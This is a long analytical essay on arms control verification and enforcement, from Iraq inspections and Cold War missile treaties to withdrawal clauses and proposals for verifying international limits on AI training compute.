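In Iraq, fear of spying proved justified. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council set up in 1991 to help disarm Iraq, eventually had cameras covering more than 300 sites. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio relay. Gellman (1999), a Washington Post reporter, wrote, citing American officials and documents, that the technicians who built the relays worked for American intelligence and had hidden antennas in them to intercept ordinary Iraqi military communications, without telling UNSCOM's leaders.

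The State Department would neither confirm nor deny the report. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, found it hard to believe, because Iraqi agents kept taking the relays apart. His successor, Richard Butler, reportedly said that if the story was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers".

UNSCOM also knowingly took part in a separate eavesdropping operation to learn how Iraq was hiding its weapons, using scanners that Time reported were Israeli. The United States gave UNSCOM the relevant intercepts and kept the rest, the Arms Control Association reported. The security service that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so information about the concealment could help someone attack him, and the United States was then supporting attempts to overthrow him. An American spokesman denied that anyone had used intelligence gathered for UNSCOM for that purpose,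 according to CBS News. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, and their targets included the security services that inspectors had been investigating.

Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at presidential palaces and security offices, and American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman draw on research by Gregory Koblentz, who used captured recordings in which Saddam and his officials discuss whether inspections would endanger the regime. Saddam's fears for the regime don't explain all of the obstruction, since Iraq was also hiding a biological weapons programme until 1995.

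After the bombing, Iraq kept UN weapons inspectors out for almost four years. In 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM, whose inspectors were on loan from their governments, with a body whose inspectors were UN employees. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, even to the palaces, and they found no banned stockpiles. The United States still invaded four months later, which casts doubt on what Coe and Vaynman believe, that there would have been no war in 2003 if Iraq could have opened up safely.

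Iran now has a similar problem. If it tells inspectors where its enriched uranium is, Israel and the United States could also learn where to bomb.

### Checking without seeing

Under "managed access", inspectors enter a sensitive site but the host limits what they see. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host remove papers, cover equipment, switch off computers and restrict chemical tests to the presence or absence of listed substances. If the host refuses access to something, it must try to prove its compliance another way. These rules cover challenge inspections, which any member can request anywhere in another member's territory. No member had requested one by 2025. The IAEA's Additional Protocol also provides for managed access, and IAEA inspectors have used it.

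A simpler method is shrouding, which the INF Treaty allowed: a host could keep an object covered if it showed that no banned missile was underneath, for example by weighing the object or lifting part of the cover. In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels to protect their design. After months of argument, the IAEA agreed to check the plant without a full view of the machines.

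A cover also makes it harder to tell whether a warhead is real. Inspectors could measure its radiation, but detailed measurements would reveal its design. An information barrier is a sealed device that takes the measurements, compares them with an agreed standard and shows only a green or red light. American scientists demonstrated one to Russian visitors at Los Alamos in 2000. Britain and Norway later built another and practised dismantling a mock weapon, with a radioactive cobalt source in place of a warhead.

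In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method of checking warheads that never records their design. The inspector first needs a genuine warhead for comparison, perhaps one picked at random from a deployed missile. If neutrons passing through it would add 300 counts to a detector, the host secretly loads the detector with 700 counts beforehand, so a matching warhead brings the total to about 1,000. Detectors at other positions start with different numbers, but all should finish near 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. To stop the host from loading false numbers to suit a fake, the inspector chooses at random which of two sets of detectors prepared by the host to use on the genuine warhead and which on the suspect one. A host that cheats has a one-in-two chance of escaping detection in each round, and about a 3 per cent chance of escaping it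 in all of five rounds. Researchers tested the idea on metal cubes in 2016.

| Method | What inspectors learn | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a factory gate | Whether a banned missile is leaving | INF Treaty |
| Shrouding | The number or size of objects, but not their design | INF Treaty, New START and some IAEA inspections |
| Managed access | Whether a site shows signs of banned activity | IAEA inspections; written into the Chemical Weapons Convention but untried in challenge inspections |
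| Information barrier for warheads | Yes or no | Trials only |
| Preloaded detectors | Whether two objects match | Laboratory tests only |

Both sides also have to trust the equipment. The host may rig a device it builds to give a false pass, while one built by the inspectors may spy on the host, as the antennas in Iraq did. One remedy is to make several identical devices, use one chosen at random and let the side that didn't build them take another apart. Daley expects a similar conflict over monitoring AI data centres. Even a trusted device can check only the warheads the host presents, so inspectors need another way to find hidden ones.

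## Retaliation, breach and withdrawal between great powers

When a great power breaches an agreement, no council can order a penalty, so the injured state's main threat is to stop complying too. This works only while the offender still wants the agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on this threat in their arms agreements, and it kept some of them going for decades.

### Leaving cities undefended

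The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed each superpower to defend two sites against long-range missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site. The Soviet Union chose Moscow. The United States built its site in North Dakota and shut it down in 1976 after a few months of operation.

Two rival governments might each promise not to defend their own cities because, with both countries exposed, neither could gain much by striking first. A country that could shoot down most of the missiles its rival had left after a first strike might attack without fearing ruin. The rival would then have to build many more missiles or, in a crisis, fire first.

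This mutual vulnerability also made the treaty easier to enforce. One illegal radar or a few dozen extra interceptors could not stop thousands of warheads, so a cheat would gain little before the other side added more warheads. The negotiators also restricted the parts of a missile defence that take longest to build. Interceptors might take months, but a large radar takes years, so new early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outward, where they would be less useful for guiding interceptors. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) argues that the superpowers used these rules to show each other that they accepted their own vulnerability, and that without this acceptance they could not later have made deep cuts in their missiles.

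American and Soviet diplomats discussed complaints in a permanent body, the Standing Consultative Commission. American officials often questioned Soviet behaviour in the early years, but most of the cases were ambiguous. According to *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (Podvig, 2000), the two sides dealt with these by agreeing on definitions, such as what counted as testing equipment "in ABM mode".

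### Cutting in stages

If two rivals agree to destroy thousands of weapons, the one that goes first takes a risk. The two can limit that risk by cutting in stages. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which took effect in 1994, set a ceiling of 9,150 strategic warheads after three years, 7,950 after five and 6,000 after seven. If one country had stopped at the first ceiling while the other went on to the second, it would have had 1,200 more warheads. That would not have been enough to disarm a rival that still had almost 8,000, and the rival could have stopped cutting too. Both countries reached the final ceiling on time, in December 2001.

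Governments can also match each other's cuts without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar promises eight days later. Both wanted to act before the Soviet Union fell apart, and a treaty would have taken years. But they arranged no inspections, and American officials later accused Russia of not keeping some of its promises. In February 2026 the American under secretary of state for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, called Russia's superiority in these weapons an "intolerable disadvantage", as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

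### Signals that an aggressor would not send

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the UN General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years, whatever the West did. It would remove 10,000 tanks from its forces in Europe and disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. It would also pull back units trained to cross rivers under fire.

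Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) explains how a first cooperative step could reassure an adversary. Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Friendly speeches don't create this belief, because an aggressor can make them too. The first step has to be large enough that an aggressor would not take it merely to set a trap, but small enough that a peaceful state could withstand being wrong about its rival.

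Both conditions can hold at once in a simplified version of Kydd's model. Suppose every state values mutual restraint at 3, an arms race at 1, and disarming while its rival arms at 0. A peaceful state values exploiting a disarmed rival at 2, but an aggressive state values it at 5. Each thinks the other is peaceful with probability p. If they have to settle everything in one step, a peaceful state expects 3p from restraint and 2p + (1−p) from arming, so it will choose restraint only if p is at least one half.

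Now let the two states divide the deal. The first step carries a share α of the stakes, and each goes on to the second only if both took the first. A peaceful state will take the first step if

α ≤ 2p

and an aggressive state will not bother to fake it if

α ≥ 4p/(1+5p)

If p is 0.3, a deal in one step is impossible, but a first step worth between 48 and 60 per cent of the stakes will reveal who is peaceful. If the step is smaller, an aggressor would cooperate at first to cheat later. If p is below 0.2, no first step will reveal who is peaceful.

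Gorbachev's cuts were a good signal because they included tanks and river-crossing units, which an army needs far more to invade West Germany than to hold its own ground. But by NATO's count, the Soviet Union and its allies had about 51,500 tanks in Europe to NATO's 16,400, and they would still have had two and a half times as many as NATO after the cuts. Brent Scowcroft, the new American national security adviser, said in January 1989 that the Cold War was not over and suggested that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western alliance. Most doubters were convinced only after Soviet troops stayed in their barracks that autumn while communist governments fell across Eastern Europe.

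If Gorbachev made the cuts because he needed the money, they were weaker evidence of his intentions. They were still some evidence, because a government planning an invasion could have saved money on something other than the tanks nearest the border. A stronger objection is that his signals were evidence only of his own intentions, and he was out of office three years later.

The model also assumes that an aggressor who feigns restraint gives up something valuable in the first step. If nearly all the gain comes at the end, an aggressive government loses little by sending the same signals as a restrained one and waiting. Patell and Guest therefore doubt that signals alone could reassure rivals who expected the United States to gain overwhelming power from AI.

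### "After detection—what?"

In January 1961, when most arms control experts were asking how to detect violations, the American strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. He pointed out that a state will not fear detection if it expects to discourage, get around or absorb the response. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) had examined four possible consequences of a violation: a reaction by world opinion, a political reaction by the injured country, military measures to restore the position that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further.

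Iklé thought people around the world would forget a breach too quickly for their opinion to do much. He also expected the injured government to hesitate, because it might not want to endanger its other policies over a breach that had already happened. Restoring the military balance would not deter much either. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, quotes Iklé's summary of the cheat's view, "heads you lose, tails we're even", meaning that a cheat who escaped detection would gain and one who was caught would be no worse off than before the treaty.

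Iklé wrote that to deter cheating, governments must be visibly ready to make a "double sacrifice". They would have to spend more on defence than they would have without a treaty, and accept the risk of a faster arms race.

Iklé's coin toss leaves out the value of the agreement itself. In the repeated game, the prospect of losing that value could sustain a treaty with a six-period lag. But if complying is worth only 1.5 to a state instead of 3, the treaty can survive a lag of at most one period. Iklé's pessimism is therefore justified when a government cares little about keeping the treaty. How much the government cared was the main difference between two famous breaches.

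### A radar in Siberia

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, far inside the Soviet Union. The radar faced north-east across Soviet territory instead of outward from the border. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reports that American analysts concluded work had been under way for several years. The United States raised the matter in the consultative commission that year, and Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space. In January 1984 the White House publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the ABM Treaty.

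The radar seems to have been meant for early warning, not to guide a nationwide missile defence, as American hardliners feared. Krepon draws on a book by two former Soviet officials, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, who wrote that the military needed an early-warning radar to cover the north-east. A lawful site such as Norilsk had terrible weather and no infrastructure for construction, so the defence minister and the General Staff chose a cheaper one inland. They prepared the space-tracking story in advance.

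Soviet officials knew the story was weak. In an internal note of December 1986, Katayev (1986), an arms control official, wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because it faced inward. In public, the Soviet Union made a counter-charge about a new American radar at Thule in Greenland. After stopping construction, it offered to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk station if the United States promised to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. Later in 1988, Gorbachev proposed turning the station into an international space centre.

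The United States insisted that the Soviet Union demolish the radar but could not decide what to do if it refused. In July 1988 Colin Powell told Ronald Reagan, in a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, that the president's advisers were split over whether to declare a "material breach", which in international law can entitle the other party to suspend or end a treaty. That September, five years after the radar's discovery, the Pentagon was still leading a study of "appropriate and proportionate responses", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

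Gorbachev wanted a treaty to cut strategic weapons, and the American government would not conclude one while the radar stood. In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, James Baker, that the Soviet Union would take the radar down. The next month Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", had been an "open violation" of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

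### A missile that stayed

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges starting at 500 kilometres, but it let each side test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. According to Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence in 2018, Russia used this exception to hide a violation. It fired a new cruise missile, the 9M729, well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then fired the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests let it develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

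Russia first denied that any such missile existed. After the United States publicly named the missile in 2017, Russia acknowledged having it but said it could fly only 480 kilometres. Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty by installing launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles. The United States replied that the launchers could fire only defensive interceptors.

| Step | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile |
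|---|---|---|
| Start of the breach | Construction began about 1979 | Flight tests began in 2008, by the American account |
| Suspicion | Satellite photograph, July 1983 | Analysts had serious concerns by the end of 2011 |
| Private complaint | 1983 | May 2013 |
| Public charge | January 1984 | July 2014 |
| American response | Refusal to conclude a strategic arms treaty | Trade restrictions and missile research from December 2017; notice of withdrawal in February 2019 |
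| Result | The Soviet Union admitted the breach in 1989 and took the radar down | The treaty ended in August 2019 and Russia kept the missile |

The United States publicly alleged the first breach about five years after it began, and the second about six years after. Each case took about a decade to reach an outcome, so the speed of detection can't explain why the outcomes differed.

The more important difference was what each government in Moscow wanted. Gorbachev wanted further treaties and was prepared to embarrass his own military to get them. Vladimir Putin had complained since 2007 that the INF Treaty bound Russia while neighbours such as China built missiles of the same range. By the time the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, Russia had annexed Crimea and was under Western sanctions. The United States offered no new agreement that Russia wanted enough to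 give up the missile.

The American threat to leave was also weak, since ending the treaty would let Russia deploy the missile openly. Donald Trump's officials wanted to leave the treaty too, partly because China had never signed it. Krepon suspects, though he calls this speculative, that Russian generals wanted to recover what Gorbachev had conceded in 1987, and that Trump's readiness to withdraw let them share the blame.

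A half-built radar was also much easier to give up than a working weapon, and satellites could confirm the radar's destruction. By 2017 Russia was deploying the missile on mobile launchers, and inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001. Russia would have needed to agree to new inspections to prove that it had destroyed every missile.

Outsiders could judge the radar from its position and direction. To judge the missile, they had to rely on secret American intelligence about its test flights, and the NATO allies did not jointly declare Russia in violation until December 2018. Well before the missile dispute, Roberts had noticed that many allied governments distrusted American evidence after Reagan's officials failed to prove that the Soviet Union and its allies had used toxins in South-East Asia and Afghanistan. But he adds that governments may find it easier to argue about evidence than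 to act on it.

American policy on the Krasnoyarsk radar was broadly the same before and after 1985, but the Soviet Union began to give way only under a new leader, so the case does not prove that firmness works. A Soviet government less interested in cutting its missiles might have finished the radar.

### Leaving by the rules

A government can also withdraw from an arms treaty. The ABM Treaty allowed a party to leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests. George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, saying that the United States needed defences against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles. The treaty ended the following June.

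Putin called the American decision to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the treaty ended, Russia declared itself free of START II, which had never taken effect and would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Yet three weeks earlier, he and George W. Bush had signed another treaty to cut each country's deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200.

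The longer-term harm from the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is harder to judge. In 2018 Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile, an underwater nuclear drone and other new weapons as Russia's answer to the withdrawal. Some of the research behind them began in Soviet times, so Russia might have continued it anyway. The United States has deployed only 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, far too few to stop a large Russian attack.

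North Korea used withdrawal rules more cynically. Under Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member can leave on three months' notice to the other members and the Security Council if it explains the extraordinary events behind its decision. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, while inspectors were asking about its undeclared plutonium, and suspended the notice one day before it ran out. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving with immediate effect, arguing that only one day of the 1993 notice remained. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

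Several governments argued that North Korea should have restarted the three-month notice period. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) says that the United Nations does not recognize the withdrawal as legitimate. The treaty's members have avoided a formal decision on it. At a meeting in 2003, the chair kept North Korea's nameplate in his custody so that nobody had to vote on whether to display it.

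### The end of New START

New START also had a withdrawal clause, but Russia chose not to use it. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. On 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying Russia could not admit American inspectors while NATO was seeking to defeat it in Ukraine. He promised to respect the treaty's limits on weapons. The treaty had no provision for suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid.

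The United States responded in kind over the next few months. It stopped sending Russia its twice-yearly weapons data and notices of missile movements, but it kept to the limits. The State Department later reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. But it had "high confidence" that there had been no large-scale activity above the limits, as the Arms Control Association notes in *New START on the Brink*.

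Reciprocity kept the main limits in place for three years after verification broke down. Both countries could still count each other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite. Each could also put extra warheads on its existing missiles fairly quickly, so neither could expect a lasting lead from doing it first.

In September 2025, Putin offered to keep observing the treaty's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. Trump at first called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called it a badly negotiated deal that Russia was "grossly" violating, and said he wanted a new and better one. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, insisted that any new agreement include China, whose arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia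 and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*. China replied that the United States and Russia should cut their arsenals first.

By December 2026 no treaty limited how many nuclear weapons the United States, Russia or China could have. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, had told parliament in February that Russia would stay within the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. The United States made no matching promise. Liang reports that negotiators discussed an informal six-month arrangement, but American officials did not confirm it. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, cited a source who said the two governments were not discussing the matter.

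This kind of restraint has a precedent. The United States never ratified the SALT II agreement of 1979, but both superpowers broadly observed its limits until Reagan abandoned them in 1986. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate that if Washington began adding warheads, Russia could add them faster. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Russia needs more warheads. In *Life after New START*, he predicted that the United States would increase its arsenal anyway and that Russia would then say it had no choice but to follow.

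Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no limits or timetable. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Before the meeting, Trump told Fox News that China had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called a hard thing to do, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*.

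In *The 700 Club*, Jeffrey Lewis (2026) proposes a more modest first step. Each country would pledge to deploy no more than 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers, the old New START limit. All three are already below that number, so none would have to make cuts, and they could count by satellite instead of admitting inspectors. Lewis concedes that the pledge would not limit warheads and that it is unclear how to count China's empty silos. He mainly hopes to gain time for talks before an arms race begins.

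China's rise makes reciprocity harder. When only two countries matter, each can answer the other's extra weapons with its own. But if the United States builds up to deter China, Russia may respond as though the new weapons were aimed at it. Third countries contributed to the end of all three treaties that the United States left or let lapse. American officials cited Iran and North Korea when they left the ABM Treaty, and China when they left the INF Treaty and declined to extend New START.

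### Should a treaty let its members leave?

Treaties rarely bind states permanently. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted roughly 1,500 withdrawals from the more than 5,400 multilateral agreements registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004. If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally allows a member to leave only if all the others consent, the parties intended to permit withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. In the last two cases, the member must give a year's notice.

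Arms treaties usually require less notice of withdrawal. The ABM and INF treaties required six months, and New START and the Non-Proliferation Treaty only three. *Exit, No Exit*, a 2010 study by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau, compared the notice periods in 86 agreements. Finke recommends four months for an agreement on AI and reports that this is at the 28th percentile of those periods. Three months is therefore short by international standards, although the dangers are unusually great. Governments may want to be able to leave quickly because their survival could depend on it.

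One objection to an exit clause is that it weakens the promise. The departing state decides for itself whether extraordinary events have occurred, so in practice it can leave whenever it likes. It can also prepare while it is still a member. North Korea produced plutonium before it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then claimed it had to give only one day's notice, which left other members no time to build up a response.

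Some states might never join a treaty without a way out. When governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, West Germany and Italy were unwilling to renounce nuclear weapons permanently while their neighbours' future was uncertain. The negotiators gave the treaty an initial term of 25 years as well as a withdrawal clause. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, and North Korea is still the only member to have announced its withdrawal.

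A state that can't leave openly may cheat in secret, which is usually worse for its partners. The Soviet Union started building the Krasnoyarsk radar about four years before anyone noticed it. By contrast, George W. Bush gave Russia six months' warning before the United States was free to build defences that the ABM Treaty banned. In the repeated game, a state that gives enough notice has no time to exploit an unsuspecting partner, so it would gain by leaving only if it had come to prefer having no agreement.

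The right to leave also helps enforce an agreement that has no other enforcer, because a state would have less to fear from cheating if its rival had to keep complying. International law allows a state to suspend a treaty after a material breach, but the state must first call the breach material, and Reagan's advisers could not agree to do that in 1988.

Exit clauses are fairly safe when both sides can rearm at the same speed, as the United States and Russia roughly could under New START. They are much more dangerous when one side could gain a decisive lead before the other caught up. A notice period helps only if it is longer than the other parties need to respond and the departing state does not start work early. The other parties can't be sure of that without inspectors, who would have to stay until the notice period ended. North Korea expelled international inspectors ten days before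 announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003.

Some members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have proposed that a state leaving the treaty should return nuclear equipment it acquired as a member, or keep it under inspection permanently. Members have discussed versions of this proposal since 2005 but have not adopted one. Even if they did, they would still need a way to recover the equipment from a state that refused to return it.

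## Checking limits on AI development

No government has yet had to show a rival that it is not training a forbidden AI model. Developers train a model by feeding it data and adjusting billions of internal numbers, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic for the most capable models. Proposals for AI agreements therefore usually set a compute threshold, the number of arithmetic operations in training above which the agreement's rules apply. Limiting what models can do would be more direct, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

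Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for limiting AI or checking the limits. (A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI training.) Four of the proposals would ban training above a stated level, which varies a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed the lowest level in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to stop the development of AI much more capable than people. Their draft treaty would also require approval and monitoring for any training run above 10²² operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, which is already above the level at which the treaty would ban training.

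### Chips, buildings and people

Chips are the easiest ingredient of AI to count. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines that print them, and three firms make their high-speed memory. Inspectors could watch a few factories and follow each new chip to the data centre that installs it. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. But China is developing its own supply chain, which inspectors would also have to cover.

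Chips that manufacturers have already sold are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But inspectors also need to know where the chips are, and the sites that Epoch has located hold only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so governments could find many more. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. They did not study consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors, and it is an open question whether someone could use those to break an agreement.

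Outsiders can also look for the buildings. Researchers usually measure a data centre's size in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the visible signs disappear as a site gets smaller:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside | Similar sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a fairly small building | Roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres are at least this big |
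| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Millions of commercial customers use about as much power |

Joshua Clymer tested a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. It recognized every one above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the claim that satellites can detect data centres with as few as about 10,000 chips rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. But nobody had tried to hide the data centres in Clymer's sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone could fully rule out a concealed site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

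The largest AI data centres use as much electricity as a small city and need transmission lines that are visible in satellite images. A government could disguise a data centre as another heavy user of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every smelter.

Finally, inspectors could keep track of the people able to advance frontier AI. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them. That is few enough to interview, but people are much easier to move than a data centre.

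### How long a forbidden run takes

The number of operations in a training run is given by

operations = chips × seconds × operations per second per chip × utilisation

An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes that they use 40 per cent of that capacity, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations takes about 29,000 chip-days.

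| Chips | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁴ (MIRI's ban) | 10²² (MIRI's monitoring level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 2.9 days | 42 minutes |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 100 | 79 years | 289 days | 2.9 days |
| 16 | 495 years | 5 years | 18 days |

The last row matters because MIRI's treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents (around $500,000 worth in 2025) without monitoring. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would reach the ban's threshold in two years instead of five. They assume the cheat uses less precise arithmetic, which is faster, and keeps the chips busy half the time. A reasonable change of assumptions can therefore cut all these times by more than half.

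Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate large data centres within "days or weeks". Under their treaty, states would have 120 days to declare their chips and would update the list at least every 90 days. A state that hid 10,000 chips from one update to the next could perform less than a third of 10²⁶ operations, but that would be enough for about thirty runs at MIRI's limit. A declared site with 100,000 chips could complete one of those runs overnight, so the treaty would also require continuous monitoring at such sites.

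A training run may resemble the version of the repeated game in which a state that cheats undisturbed for k periods wins a lasting advantage, where k is the time the run takes. A finished model is a file, so its owner can copy it, and can hide it much more easily than the chips that produced it. Daley writes that a system that detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

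A low limit is still useful because it makes the early part of a large training run illegal, which gives inspectors more time to find it. A state that had just crossed 10²⁴ would have done less training than DeepSeek did for V3, so it would probably have to go much further to gain a decisive lead. With 10,000 hidden chips, it would need another 286 days to reach 10²⁶. Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly to leave such a margin, but nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

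### Six ways to check a declared data centre

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. A data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on 18 expert interviews to describe six "layers" of verification, each of which they think could eventually check compliance by itself.

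| Layer | What it examines | What it might expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records the chip keeps of its own activity | Potentially everything the chip does | Companies sell early versions; resisting a hostile state needs new designs |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Code and model weights, if the tap leaks | Could fit existing chips, but the devices and analysis need research |
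| Power meters and other sensors | How hard the chips are working | How busy the site is, and when | Needs sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and better methods of analysis |
| Whistleblowers | What staff know | Anything a member of staff reveals | Ready; depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Contradictions in what staff tell inspectors | Unrelated secrets that staff let slip | Ready; depends on how well people lie |
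| National intelligence | Messages, networks and human sources | Whatever spies can collect | In use; other countries can't easily check the findings |

In the layer that uses sensors, the operator declares every job its chips have run. Inspectors rerun some of these jobs on computers that both sides trust, to check whether they give the declared results. They then use power readings to estimate the chips' total work and subtract the work the declared jobs required. The site passes if the remainder is too small for a forbidden run.

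Nuclear accountants do something similar when they calculate material unaccounted for, and they have the same problem at large sites, where a small unexplained share can be a large amount. If inspectors can explain 99 per cent of the work that 100,000 chips do in a year, the unexplained 1 per cent is 365,000 chip-days. That is enough for only an eighth of a run of 10²⁶ operations, but for more than twelve runs at MIRI's limit.

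Baker and colleagues limited their study to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Even at the lower end of that range, 5,000 chips working for 90 days could do about fifteen times as much training as MIRI's treaty allows. Their conclusions are therefore good evidence about checking limits near today's frontier, but they don't show whether anyone could check the much lower limit that MIRI wants.

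They also found that a determined state could probably get round the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Until then, verification would depend on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If each had an independent one-in-two chance of exposing a breach, all three would miss it one time in eight. But the same security service can frighten whistleblowers, coach staff for interviews and catch foreign spies, so a state that defeats one method is likely to defeat the others too.

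### What is possible now, and what needs years

In 2025 a large group based mainly at Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, reached three main conclusions:

1. States could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology, and with serious effort they could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years.
2. Technical and political barriers would make some activities very hard to check, especially the use of AI in weapons and other mobile devices.
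3. Research and policy changes now would make later agreements cheaper and safer to verify.

Most of the "many agreements" in the first conclusion do not limit AI development. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify a deal to pool resources for a common project. States could also verify the sharing of chips or knowledge, provided the giver accepts the risk of misuse. According to the report, they cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, and could do so only after five years of serious work.

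Harack and colleagues made the problem deliberately hard for themselves. They assumed that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that better methods will quickly reduce the chips needed, and that armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work which a treaty might also have to govern. Their main scheme therefore tries to prove what a computer did without showing anyone the data. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, explains it in roughly these steps:

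1. While the inspected state's chips run, trusted hardware records a cryptographic commitment, a kind of fingerprint that identifies the data without revealing it.
2. The state later takes the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides oversee.
3. Computers there calculate the fingerprint again. If it doesn't match, the state has brought the wrong data.
4. If it matches, the computers run an agreed test, such as whether a training run stayed below the limit, and release only the result.

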